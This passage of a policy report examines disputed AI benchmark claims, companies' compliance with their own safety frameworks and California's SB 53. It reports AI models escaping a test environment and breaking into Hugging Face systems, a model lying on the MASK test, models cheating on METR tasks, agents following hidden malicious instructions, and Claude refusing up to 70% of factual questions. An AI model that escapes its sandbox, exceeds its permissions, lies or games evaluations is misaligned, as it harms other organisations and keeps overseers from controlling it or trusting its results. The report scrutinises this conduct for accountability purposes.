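The GAO did not disclose which products produced which results, or its prompts and methods, because it feared that others might repeat the tests. The results were also unsuitable for ranking the products, because the products had faced different scenarios and, as the GAO agreed with Anthropic, there were too few trials.

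Concealing names can weaken the incentive to improve. Suppose a report says that one of four products failed, and the company responsible would lose $80 million in business if the report named it. If the report names no one and customers spread the blame evenly, each company loses $20 million. A company that could fix its product for $30 million would do so if it expected to be named, but not otherwise. The GAO's results were less anonymous than this, because all four products failed and the report listed all four. Readers could tell that each company's product had failed, but not how badly it had failed compared with its competitors' products.

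All four companies say their safeguards have improved since the spring. *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement to ABC News that the tests used an older ChatGPT and that it has since made considerable safety improvements. OpenAI also ran the requests behind 325 of the original responses through its newer GPT-6 Astra model and reported more refusals and safer answers. Nobody outside OpenAI has verified this, and a model that refuses requests its maker has already studied may still comply with new ones. Any improvement could also have come from ordinary updates that the companies would have made without the GAO.

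Raji and Buolamwini could measure change because they had a published error rate for each product. Only the GAO can do the same with its results, because outsiders don't know which product did what. It could repeat the tests on newer models with new requests and publish how much each product had changed, without revealing the test methods. The GAO made no recommendations to the companies. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had asked for the investigation, plans to hold hearings on AI safety early in the new Congress and is considering a requirement for more rigorous testing.

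## Capability claims retested by rivals and independent evaluators

Anyone with access to a released model can rerun a public benchmark on it, whereas only the GAO can repeat its chatbot tests. Outside checking should be most likely to deter misreporting here, since a company that inflates a score can expect someone to publish a lower one. Even so, companies got into public disputes over headline scores in February 2025, twice in April 2025, and in September 2026.

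### Grok 3 and the number of attempts

In February 2025 xAI published a chart in which two versions of its new model, Grok 3, beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high on AIME 2025, a set of questions from an American mathematics competition. *Did xAI lie about Grok 3's benchmarks* (2025) reports that an OpenAI employee accused xAI of publishing misleading results.

The models had not had the same number of attempts. xAI got its highest scores by having Grok 3 answer each question 64 times and counting only its most common answer. This can raise a score a lot, because if a model gets a question right on 60% of its attempts, its most common answer will be right more than 90% of the time. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* reports scores of 93.3% for Grok 3 and 90.8% for its smaller version with this method, compared with 86.6% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. With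 a single attempt per question, Grok 3 scored 77.3% and the smaller version 82%, both below OpenAI's model.

xAI had also published the single-attempt scores, so nobody had to rerun the test to discover this. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, insisted that the company was in the right. LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* (2025) mentions the counter-charge that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts. But those charts compared OpenAI's own models with each other, so they didn't make a competitor look worse.

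Outside tests broadly supported xAI's claims for its next model, Grok 4. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis found it ahead of leading rivals on several benchmarks. In *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, the research institute Epoch AI reports that it scored 88% on a mix of mathematics competitions, compared with 85% for the previous best models. xAI may have learned from the dispute, but a company also has less reason to present its results in a flattering way when its model is stronger.

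### Llama 4 on the LMArena leaderboard

LMArena is a website where people see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the one they prefer. It turns the votes into ratings, and a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it announced that an "experimental chat version" of one model, Maverick, had scored 1417, as the programmer Willison recorded in *Llama 4*. That score put it in second place, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, but people couldn't download that version. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that LMArena then added the downloadable version, which came 32nd.

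Meta said it experiments with many versions and had tuned this one for conversation. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that the entry's name included "Experimental". LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and it published more than 2,000 of the votes with the answers people had compared. Llama 4's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

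Meta denied inflating its scores. In January 2026 its departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, The Decoder's summary of the interview, shows that LeCun had other complaints about Meta and was leaving to start his own company, so he was not a neutral witness. But his account fits what LMArena had already found. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg was furious and that many people left the AI division. If the benchmark affair contributed to either, exposure hurt the staff involved even though no regulator had acted.

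### Publishing only the best of many tests

A company can also raise its score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased versions on LMArena in the month before Llama 4 came out, or 43 counting those on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

Testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score helps a developer even if all the versions are equally good, because each rating depends partly on luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering the same model twice without telling LMArena. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. With errors of that size, the luckiest of 27 identical entries would on average score about 21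 points too high.

LMArena replied in *Our response* that the two scores were within the normal margin of error. It calculated that 50 tests would boost a score by only about 11 points, and that this boost shrinks towards zero as new users vote on the released model. Singh and colleagues describe the gain in their simulation inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena also objected that they had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. LMArena seems to be right that luck alone brings a small and temporary advantage, but that could hardly explain a fall from second place to 32nd.

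However, versions can also differ in ways that voters notice. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model. They scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models ranked between them. If one version really is better at winning votes, new votes won't remove its advantage. LMArena thinks it is good for companies to find their best model by entering several versions. Willison objects that this encourages them to game the system and hides scores that would help outsiders judge how well a company builds models.

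The study's lead researchers work at Cohere, a rival developer, and they began it after noticing that LMArena seemed to show one of Cohere's models to users too rarely. They disclosed this, and several co-authors work at universities. LMArena replied that in 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two or three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Even so, Cohere's interest in the result led to a useful investigation that companies benefiting from the practice had little reason to do.

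Under its September 2025 policy, LMArena lists only publicly available models and marks a score as preliminary if it is based on votes cast before the model's release. These rules would have kept Meta's experimental entry off the leaderboard. But a company may still test several versions privately without publishing the scores of those it abandons.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that the company's unreleased o3 model could solve over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which no other company's model had passed 2%. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*.

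Chen had said that the 25% came from internal tests with "aggressive" computing settings, and OpenAI's published results in December included a lower score that matched Epoch's. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*, reports that OpenAI also said it had tuned the released version for speed. The claim therefore wasn't a lie, but a customer who remembered only the 25% would have expected the released model to be much better at mathematics than it was.

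Epoch published the lower score even though OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch admits that it had not explained this relationship clearly enough. The correction may not have hurt OpenAI much. Crouse (2025) notes in *OpenAI's o3* that newer OpenAI models were by then doing better than o3 on the same test.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

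ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules an AI model has to work out for itself. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company's new model had scored 99.9%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, confirmed that figure the same day but also published a score of 62.7% from its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls, among other things, what the model can remember.

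The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. OpenAI's score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
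|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had already argued for its own settings in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the test's public games with the standard harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. OpenAI uses the same settings in its products, so it can reasonably argue that they show what customers will get. ARC Prize considers the standard harness fairer for comparing companies, but it now reports both kinds of result and labels them.

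OpenAI's comparison with other models is harder to defend. Its table put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the Sol and Opus scores came from the standard harness. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had used OpenAI's harness, but did not say that the other models had used a different one. OpenAI also knew from its July tests that its settings roughly tripled Sol's score on the public games.

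The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says the fair comparison for the two OpenAI models is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement. Claude Opus 5 might also have scored higher with a different harness, since one built by Nvidia helped it clear every level.

ARC Prize published the lower score on launch day, but the flattering comparison still spread. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness.

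OpenAI also kept changing its launch announcement. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies and found changes to five sets of scores after the first version. Three of the changes made Astra look better against other models and two made it look worse, although The Next Web says the pattern "runs mostly one way". OpenAI said it was correcting the scores so that users could make meaningful comparisons. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers for its marketing.

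A draft sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, the score ARC Prize measured at maximum effort. The published 99.9% came from a lower effort setting. Publishing the higher score follows OpenAI's stated rule of reporting the best score at any effort level, but it is also a small example of choosing the best of several tests. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are normal. He wants companies to say what they changed in a test whenever they revise a score.

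### How rivals report each other's results

The challenger in Cameron and Gordon's model publishes bad news about an incumbent and hides good news. AI companies' published comparisons seem less one-sided. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well AI agents carry out tasks through a computer's command line. Anthropic reported the same score for Astra, so it probably copied OpenAI's figure. Artificial Analysis ran the test itself and got 60%.

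OpenAI was less consistent about one of Anthropic's scores. Forlini found that it first gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 87.8% on FrontierMath's hardest problems, then 78%, then 83%. OpenAI's page later showed 87.8% again. The 78% score would have made Astra's lead about 20 points instead of 10. Archived copies show the changes but not why OpenAI made them. OpenAI also raised two Anthropic scores on a health benchmark for which it had tested the Claude models itself.

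Companies sometimes alter the tests too. According to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 used modified tasks and grading on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer. OpenAI's table used scores from the official settings. OpenAI was checking a rival's method in public, but few customers are likely to read the footnote.

In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published safety tests they had run on each other's models with some safeguards relaxed. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions on a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests, but judged o3 at least as well behaved as its own models overall. Each company was therefore willing to publish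 some results that favoured the other. But they had agreed to the exercise in advance and measured behaviour instead of checking published scores, so it is weak evidence of what a hostile rival would do.

A government can also have a stake in the result. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek trailed American ones in performance, cost and security. In one test, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were given. The Commerce Secretary used the findings to warn against relying on foreign AI, which is a reason to repeat the tests rather than dismiss them. Independent researchers can repeat them without the company's permission because anyone can download DeepSeek's models.

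Even a tester with no stake in the result can get very different results by changing one scoring rule. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, but cheats on 20 of those 60. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 50% if the tester leaves those attempts out. The model is therefore above, below or exactly at METR's halfway mark, depending on the rule. A company and a critic could report figures as far apart as METR's without either being dishonest, provided each stated its rule.

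### What exaggerated AI claims have cost

US authorities have acted against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. The best-known cases of 2024 and early 2025 involved fairly small firms.

| Company | Claim | What the authorities alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser (2024) | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had no such capability | $225,000 penalty |
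| Global Predictions, an investment adviser (2024) | It was the first regulated AI financial adviser | It could not support the claim | $175,000 penalty |
| DoNotPay, an online legal service (2024) | It offered a "robot lawyer" | It had not tested whether the service matched a human lawyer | $193,000 payment |
| Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company (2025) | Its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help | No fine |
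| Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text (2025) | Its detector was 98% accurate | Independent testing found 53% on general text | An order to have evidence for future claims |
| Nate, a shopping app (2025) | Its AI completed purchases automatically | Workers completed them by hand | Criminal and civil charges against the founder |

None of these companies was a frontier developer. The three payments total $593,000, which would be trivial for a company such as OpenAI or Meta, although Nate's founder faced possible prison time. Nate was privately owned, and prosecutors accused its founder of misleading investors who had put in more than $42 million. A frontier developer could therefore face similar charges without selling shares to the public.

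The Workado case is the closest to a disputed benchmark score, because an outside test contradicted a specific number. Frontier developers' disputed scores are harder to punish because the companies usually ran a real test and disclosed at least some of the conditions. A regulator would have to show that the overall impression misled customers or investors. Meta's announcement, for instance, said that the 1417 score belonged to an experimental version.

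### Whether later claims became more careful

In all four disputes, the company tested its own model under conditions that customers or competing models did not get. In 2025 an OpenAI employee objected that xAI's chart gave Grok 3 an advantage over an OpenAI model, but in 2026 OpenAI's own table gave Astra an advantage over an Anthropic model.

OpenAI disclosed more about Astra than Meta had about Llama 4. It explained in footnotes how it obtained many of the scores, and it included some unflattering ones. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, its table gave Astra 61.2, barely above Sol's 60.9 and well below Fable 5.1's 65.7. Readers could have looked up those scores elsewhere, so OpenAI had little to gain by changing them. This fits the idea that companies are more accurate about claims that outsiders can easily check.

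The table also had gaps that favored Astra. It left Fable 5.1's score blank on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, where The Next Web reports that Fable 5.1 led Astra 70 to 67. OpenAI may not have had that score in time to include it.

Outsiders can do much less to check a company's private tests. Four of the six rows in OpenAI's table of alignment results, which cover whether Astra behaves as its users intend, are labeled "internal". One of the four is the rate at which Astra makes things up, which OpenAI first gave as 4.2%, then as 2%, then as 4.2% again. Reuel and Hardy told Forlini that the system card did not give the number of questions in that test, so nobody outside OpenAI could work out which figure was right.

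## Alleged breaches of published safety rules

Outsiders can't rerun a company's internal tests, but they can compare its published safety rules with what it does when it releases a model. Watchdog groups, chiefly the Midas Project, have used such comparisons to make several accusations that developers broke their own rules. Until California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, an American developer that did so risked little more than embarrassment. The law requires developers to follow the rules they publish.

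### What SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require

SB 53 covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires these larger companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the precautions it takes when a model reaches one, both of which the company chooses itself.

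The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a company follows its framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company may change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

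Only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking these rules, and the fine is at most $1 million per violation. Employees can sue if the company punishes them for reporting a danger or a breach. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, this protection covers staff who assess, manage or address critical safety incidents. A salesperson who discovered a false safety claim would probably not qualify.

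Legislators dropped the bill's requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines on providers of general-purpose models. The table assumes a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, about the rate Gallagher gives for Anthropic in early 2026.

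| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Maximum for the example company | $1 million per violation | $600 million |
| Who enforces it | The state attorney general | The European Commission |
| Misleading statements | Bans them, whether the audience is the public or the state | Allows fines for misleading answers to the Commission's requests |

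A $600 million fine would be enough to deter a false report worth $100 million even if monitors caught only 30% of such reports. But the Commission gained the power to impose these fines only in August 2026, after most of the events below.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two danger levels, High and Critical. On 5 February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity.

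According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models*, that rating is supposed to trigger four kinds of protection: tighter security, safeguards against misuse by outsiders, help for people defending computer systems, and safeguards against misalignment when the company uses the model heavily in its own research. Misalignment here means that the model deceives its developers, hides its abilities or otherwise works against their intentions.

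The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards. Five days after the release, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the allegation was potentially the first test of SB 53.

OpenAI had already published most of the relevant facts. The introduction to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) said that the High rating activated "the associated safeguards". The safeguards described in the card were mostly aimed at malicious users. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and restricted suspicious accounts. In a later passage on its own staff's use of the model, OpenAI conceded that its monitoring of that use did not run in real time, and so fell short of what a formal report on safeguards for internal use would require.

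OpenAI's defence, given in a note in the same passage, was that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the company had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The dispute is therefore over whether long-range autonomy is a condition for the safeguards. Nolan's summary of the framework doesn't mention this condition, and OpenAI admitted that a reader could think the safeguards applied without it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project's side.

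Even on OpenAI's reading, the defence works only if the model lacked long-range autonomy, and the evidence on that is mixed. OpenAI had no robust test for such autonomy and relied on substitutes and its experts' judgement. Its system card also said that the model's results in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of work. But the outside security firm Irregular reported in *Model Evaluation* that the model finished none of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios and consistently failed to adapt when its early assumptions proved wrong.

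OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out. It also had no robust way to rule out long-range autonomy, but it proceeded as if the model lacked that capability. The cybersecurity precaution was compatible with releasing the model on schedule, while a similar precaution for autonomy might have delayed the release. One would expect this pattern from the pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic, but the pattern doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI reasoned this way.

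This is a fairly weak case of misreporting, because OpenAI disclosed both its interpretation of the rule and the gap in its monitoring on the day of release. A less candid system card would have given its critics less evidence. The Midas Project's better point is that if OpenAI thought the rule was unclear, it could have rewritten it before the release instead of explaining it in the system card for the model that seemed to break it.

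The attorney general's office told Nolan that it would not confirm or deny any investigation. It had announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex by mid-November.

### Google's Deep Think

The Midas Project's accusation against Google concerns Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini models that spends longer on hard problems. Google promises in its framework to run new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated Deep Think that scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2. Gemini 3 Pro, the model Google had evaluated, had scored 31.1%.

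When asked about new evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had probably run on 3.1 Pro from the start, which would mean that users had a new frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of the old one.

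If she is right, Google's first reply was false, which would make this a more serious case than OpenAI's. But the inference rests on the release dates and the jump in the score. Some of the jump may have come from giving the model more time to think, since the comparison pits Deep Think against the ordinary version of Gemini 3 Pro. Google's internal records could settle the matter, but no outsider has published any.

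Google's first reply also doesn't fully address the rule, which, as Gallagher quotes it, depends on how much an update improves performance, regardless of the underlying model. The further evaluations may have met the rule, but if Google didn't publish them, outsiders can only rely on what Google says about them.

### xAI's limit on lying

The clearest mismatch between a published rule and a release came from xAI in August 2025, before SB 53 took effect. xAI's framework said the company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. One week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test.

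xAI's explanation was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for programming. Gallagher objects that a model which carries out tasks on its own is arguably more dangerous if it lies, because people check less of what it does. Her objection seems right for an agent with access to a company's code, but xAI's argument is not absurd, since MASK mainly tests what a model tells people. The trouble is that xAI invoked the exception when it had a model to release.

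xAI published the score itself, so this looks like a broken promise rather than a concealed result. It was easy to spot because the rule contained a number. OpenAI and its critics could argue for months about what "High" required, but nobody can dispute that 71.9 is more than 50. A company that wants to avoid such accusations therefore has a reason to leave numbers out of its next framework.

The later xAI model that scored 49% was Grok 4.1 Thinking. The rule may have led xAI to make the model more honest, or xAI may only have adjusted the model or the test to meet the limit.

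### Anthropic's two sets of rules

Anthropic instead changed its promises in public. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published the Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, with tiers of risk but no binding precautions for them. The detailed promises stayed in the scaling policy, which remained voluntary. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote that policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place.

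The company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that Anthropic couldn't make one-sided commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher accepts that the competitive pressure was real but thinks the result shows that even a company that had endorsed the law will make as few legally binding promises as it can.

Neither change was a false report. Anthropic published both documents, so anyone could compare the old scaling policy with the new one. A reader who relied on the promise to pause in 2025 had reason to feel misled, because Karnofsky was already arguing inside the company for a change. But a proposal to change a rule doesn't make the rule false while it is in force, and a company could hardly announce every internal argument about its policies.

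A company has a legal incentive to keep its detailed promises out of the binding document. Suppose each specific promise has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, through accident or commercial pressure. A company with ten binding promises has about a 40% chance of at least one breach that year, and a company with two has just under a 10% chance. If a breach can bring a fine and a lawsuit, cutting the binding promises from ten to two reduces the company's legal risk by about three-quarters, even if its conduct stays the same.

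The compliance document is also the best evidence that SB 53 affected a company before anyone had enforced it. The law changed what Anthropic was willing to commit to legally, which is one of the ways monitoring can backfire in the models. This is a single case, and Anthropic may have written a separate document for other reasons, such as the many differences between the law's requirements and its scaling policy.

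### Whether OpenAI's models had reached Critical

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face. The company had treated GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity. Critics asked whether these models had reached Critical, the level at which the framework says OpenAI will "halt further development" until it specifies safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

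A model reaches Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out an entirely new strategy against a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the models had reached the Critical threshold on a plain reading of the framework, because they had worked independently over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. He also told Nolan that the wording was open to dispute, because it wasn't clear that the flaws were of the most severe kind. That doubt affects only the first way to reach the threshold. The second depends on whether the attack strategy was new and whether Hugging Face was well defended, and the framework leaves both terms open to argument.

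OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the level. A spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. This was a reasonable reply a few days after an unprecedented failure, but it also delayed a finding that would have required the company to stop work.

The July incident also weakened OpenAI's February defence that misalignment safeguards were unnecessary without long-range autonomy. Models that reportedly worked on their own for days seem to have that autonomy, so Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI had answered the accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex by adding a condition to its rule, but the condition gave critics a more specific standard for later models.

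In August, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level of cybersecurity risk for its next model, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI classified the model as the first at that level in *Path to Astra*, and two days later the company began a limited release.

In between, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, four days before the announcement. Whether this honoured the promise to halt depends on when OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical and whether it had specified the required safeguards by the time it resumed training. The designation applied to Astra, so it doesn't establish what level the July models had reached.

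### The attorney general's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said in February that his office was building up its own AI expertise, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). In September he opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and then issued a subpoena, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

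In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that they had already escaped. He calls these assurances misleading and says that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. He also accuses the company of obstructing his inquiry by answering subpoenas mainly with blog posts and redacted messages.

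OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The second point may be true, but it doesn't answer the allegation, because other companies' failures don't make OpenAI's assurances accurate. No court had ruled on the allegations when International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) described the case.

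The complaint's title page cites two older laws but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the other law concerns public nuisances. SB 53 may have been little use here. According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), the July incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. In August, OpenAI had asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing, which would have covered such incidents. The request is only modest evidence that OpenAI has changed its mind about the law, because the extension would also bind its competitors.

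Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. A defendant would have to commit 400 violations to owe as much as a single maximum fine under SB 53, so the total depends heavily on how the court counts violations. The other remedies could cost OpenAI much more. Bonta wants the court to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and to order OpenAI to monitor its models and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

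Four days earlier, several advocacy groups had used the same competition law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. They can't sue under SB 53, because only the attorney general can enforce it against developers. In their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they ask for court orders but no money. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want to halt further development. That goal is far more ambitious than correcting a misleading statement, but if courts let such cases go ahead, watchdogs will no longer have to persuade a busy attorney general to act.

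### Whether the February accusation changed anything

There is little sign that the Midas Project's accusation led OpenAI to classify later models more strictly, document them more fully or add the missing safeguards. If the accusation had deterred OpenAI from stretching its rules, it should have led to at least one of these changes.

OpenAI classified Astra cautiously, but it had used the same reasoning before anyone had accused it of anything, when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High because it could not rule that level out. Its caution with Astra may therefore have come from an existing policy and more capable models.

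The misalignment safeguards are a better test, because they were the subject of the complaint. In February, OpenAI promised to clarify the framework in a future version. Five months later, in July, Nolan found that experts were still questioning whether OpenAI had put the safeguards in place. OpenAI started rewriting its safety rules in August. Constantin attributes this to the Hugging Face attack, so the attack seems to have prompted a change that the complaint had not.

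The February dispute may have had effects that nobody outside OpenAI could see. Staff who had watched critics read one system card line by line may have written the next more carefully, or raised the question of autonomy earlier. The accusation also put OpenAI's interpretation on record, and critics used that interpretation in July. Neither effect prevented the failure that followed.

The other companies offer no better evidence. Anthropic had been considering its new policy for about a year, so it can't have been a response to the accusations of early 2026. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card, as it normally would. xAI's later model scored just inside the limit, but nobody outside the company knows how much critics influenced that.

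### Who should write the rules

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, has argued that a strength of SB 53 is that it doesn't prescribe what a framework must contain. He thinks AI is changing too fast for officials to know the best standards, and that people who understand the technology should take the lead.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on how to put SB 53 into practice, makes this case more fully. Governments that regulate too early may lock in ineffective rules, and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this problem by letting companies design their own precautions while requiring them to disclose the evidence, which government bodies can then check. Ball advised on the report, and one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, so the people defending flexible rules have some connection to the companies that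 benefit from them. The argument is still worth taking seriously because a limit based on today's tests could be useless in a year, and OpenAI's difficulty in measuring autonomy shows that sometimes there is no good test to write into law.

Gallagher replies that checking achieves little when the company has written itself easy rules. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic follows its compliance framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to satisfy. She agrees with Ball that officials shouldn't write the technical standards, but doesn't think the companies should either. Her model is American accounting, where an expert non-profit board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. She also mentions the proposal for licensed private regulators, which Bova and colleagues modelled.

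Accounting is an imperfect comparison, because accountants broadly agree on how to measure a company's cash, while AI evaluators don't agree on how to measure autonomy. Outside rules could also recreate the pressure Karnofsky described if they severely penalized honest findings of danger.

But the cases suggest that an independent body could help even before the science is settled. It could have decided beforehand whether a company without a reliable test of long-range autonomy, as OpenAI was in February, must assume that the capability is present, though it couldn't have supplied the test. It could also have ruled on whether xAI's limit covered programming models before xAI had one ready to sell. A more modest reform would leave companies free to write and revise their rules but hold each model to the version in force when its training began. Companies could still adapt their rules to new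 evidence, but they couldn't invoke a newly found ambiguity or exception in the week of a launch.

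## Who first disclosed the AI incidents of 2026

Critics can catch a company breaking its own rules by comparing two published documents, but an incident the company keeps quiet about is harder to catch because there is nothing to compare. During 2026, models from several developers acted on other organisations' systems without permission, mostly in training or testing. If fear of outside monitors made developers report honestly, they should have announced these incidents promptly, before a victim or a journalist could.

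| Case | Event | Developer knew | Developer told affected party | Public learned | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
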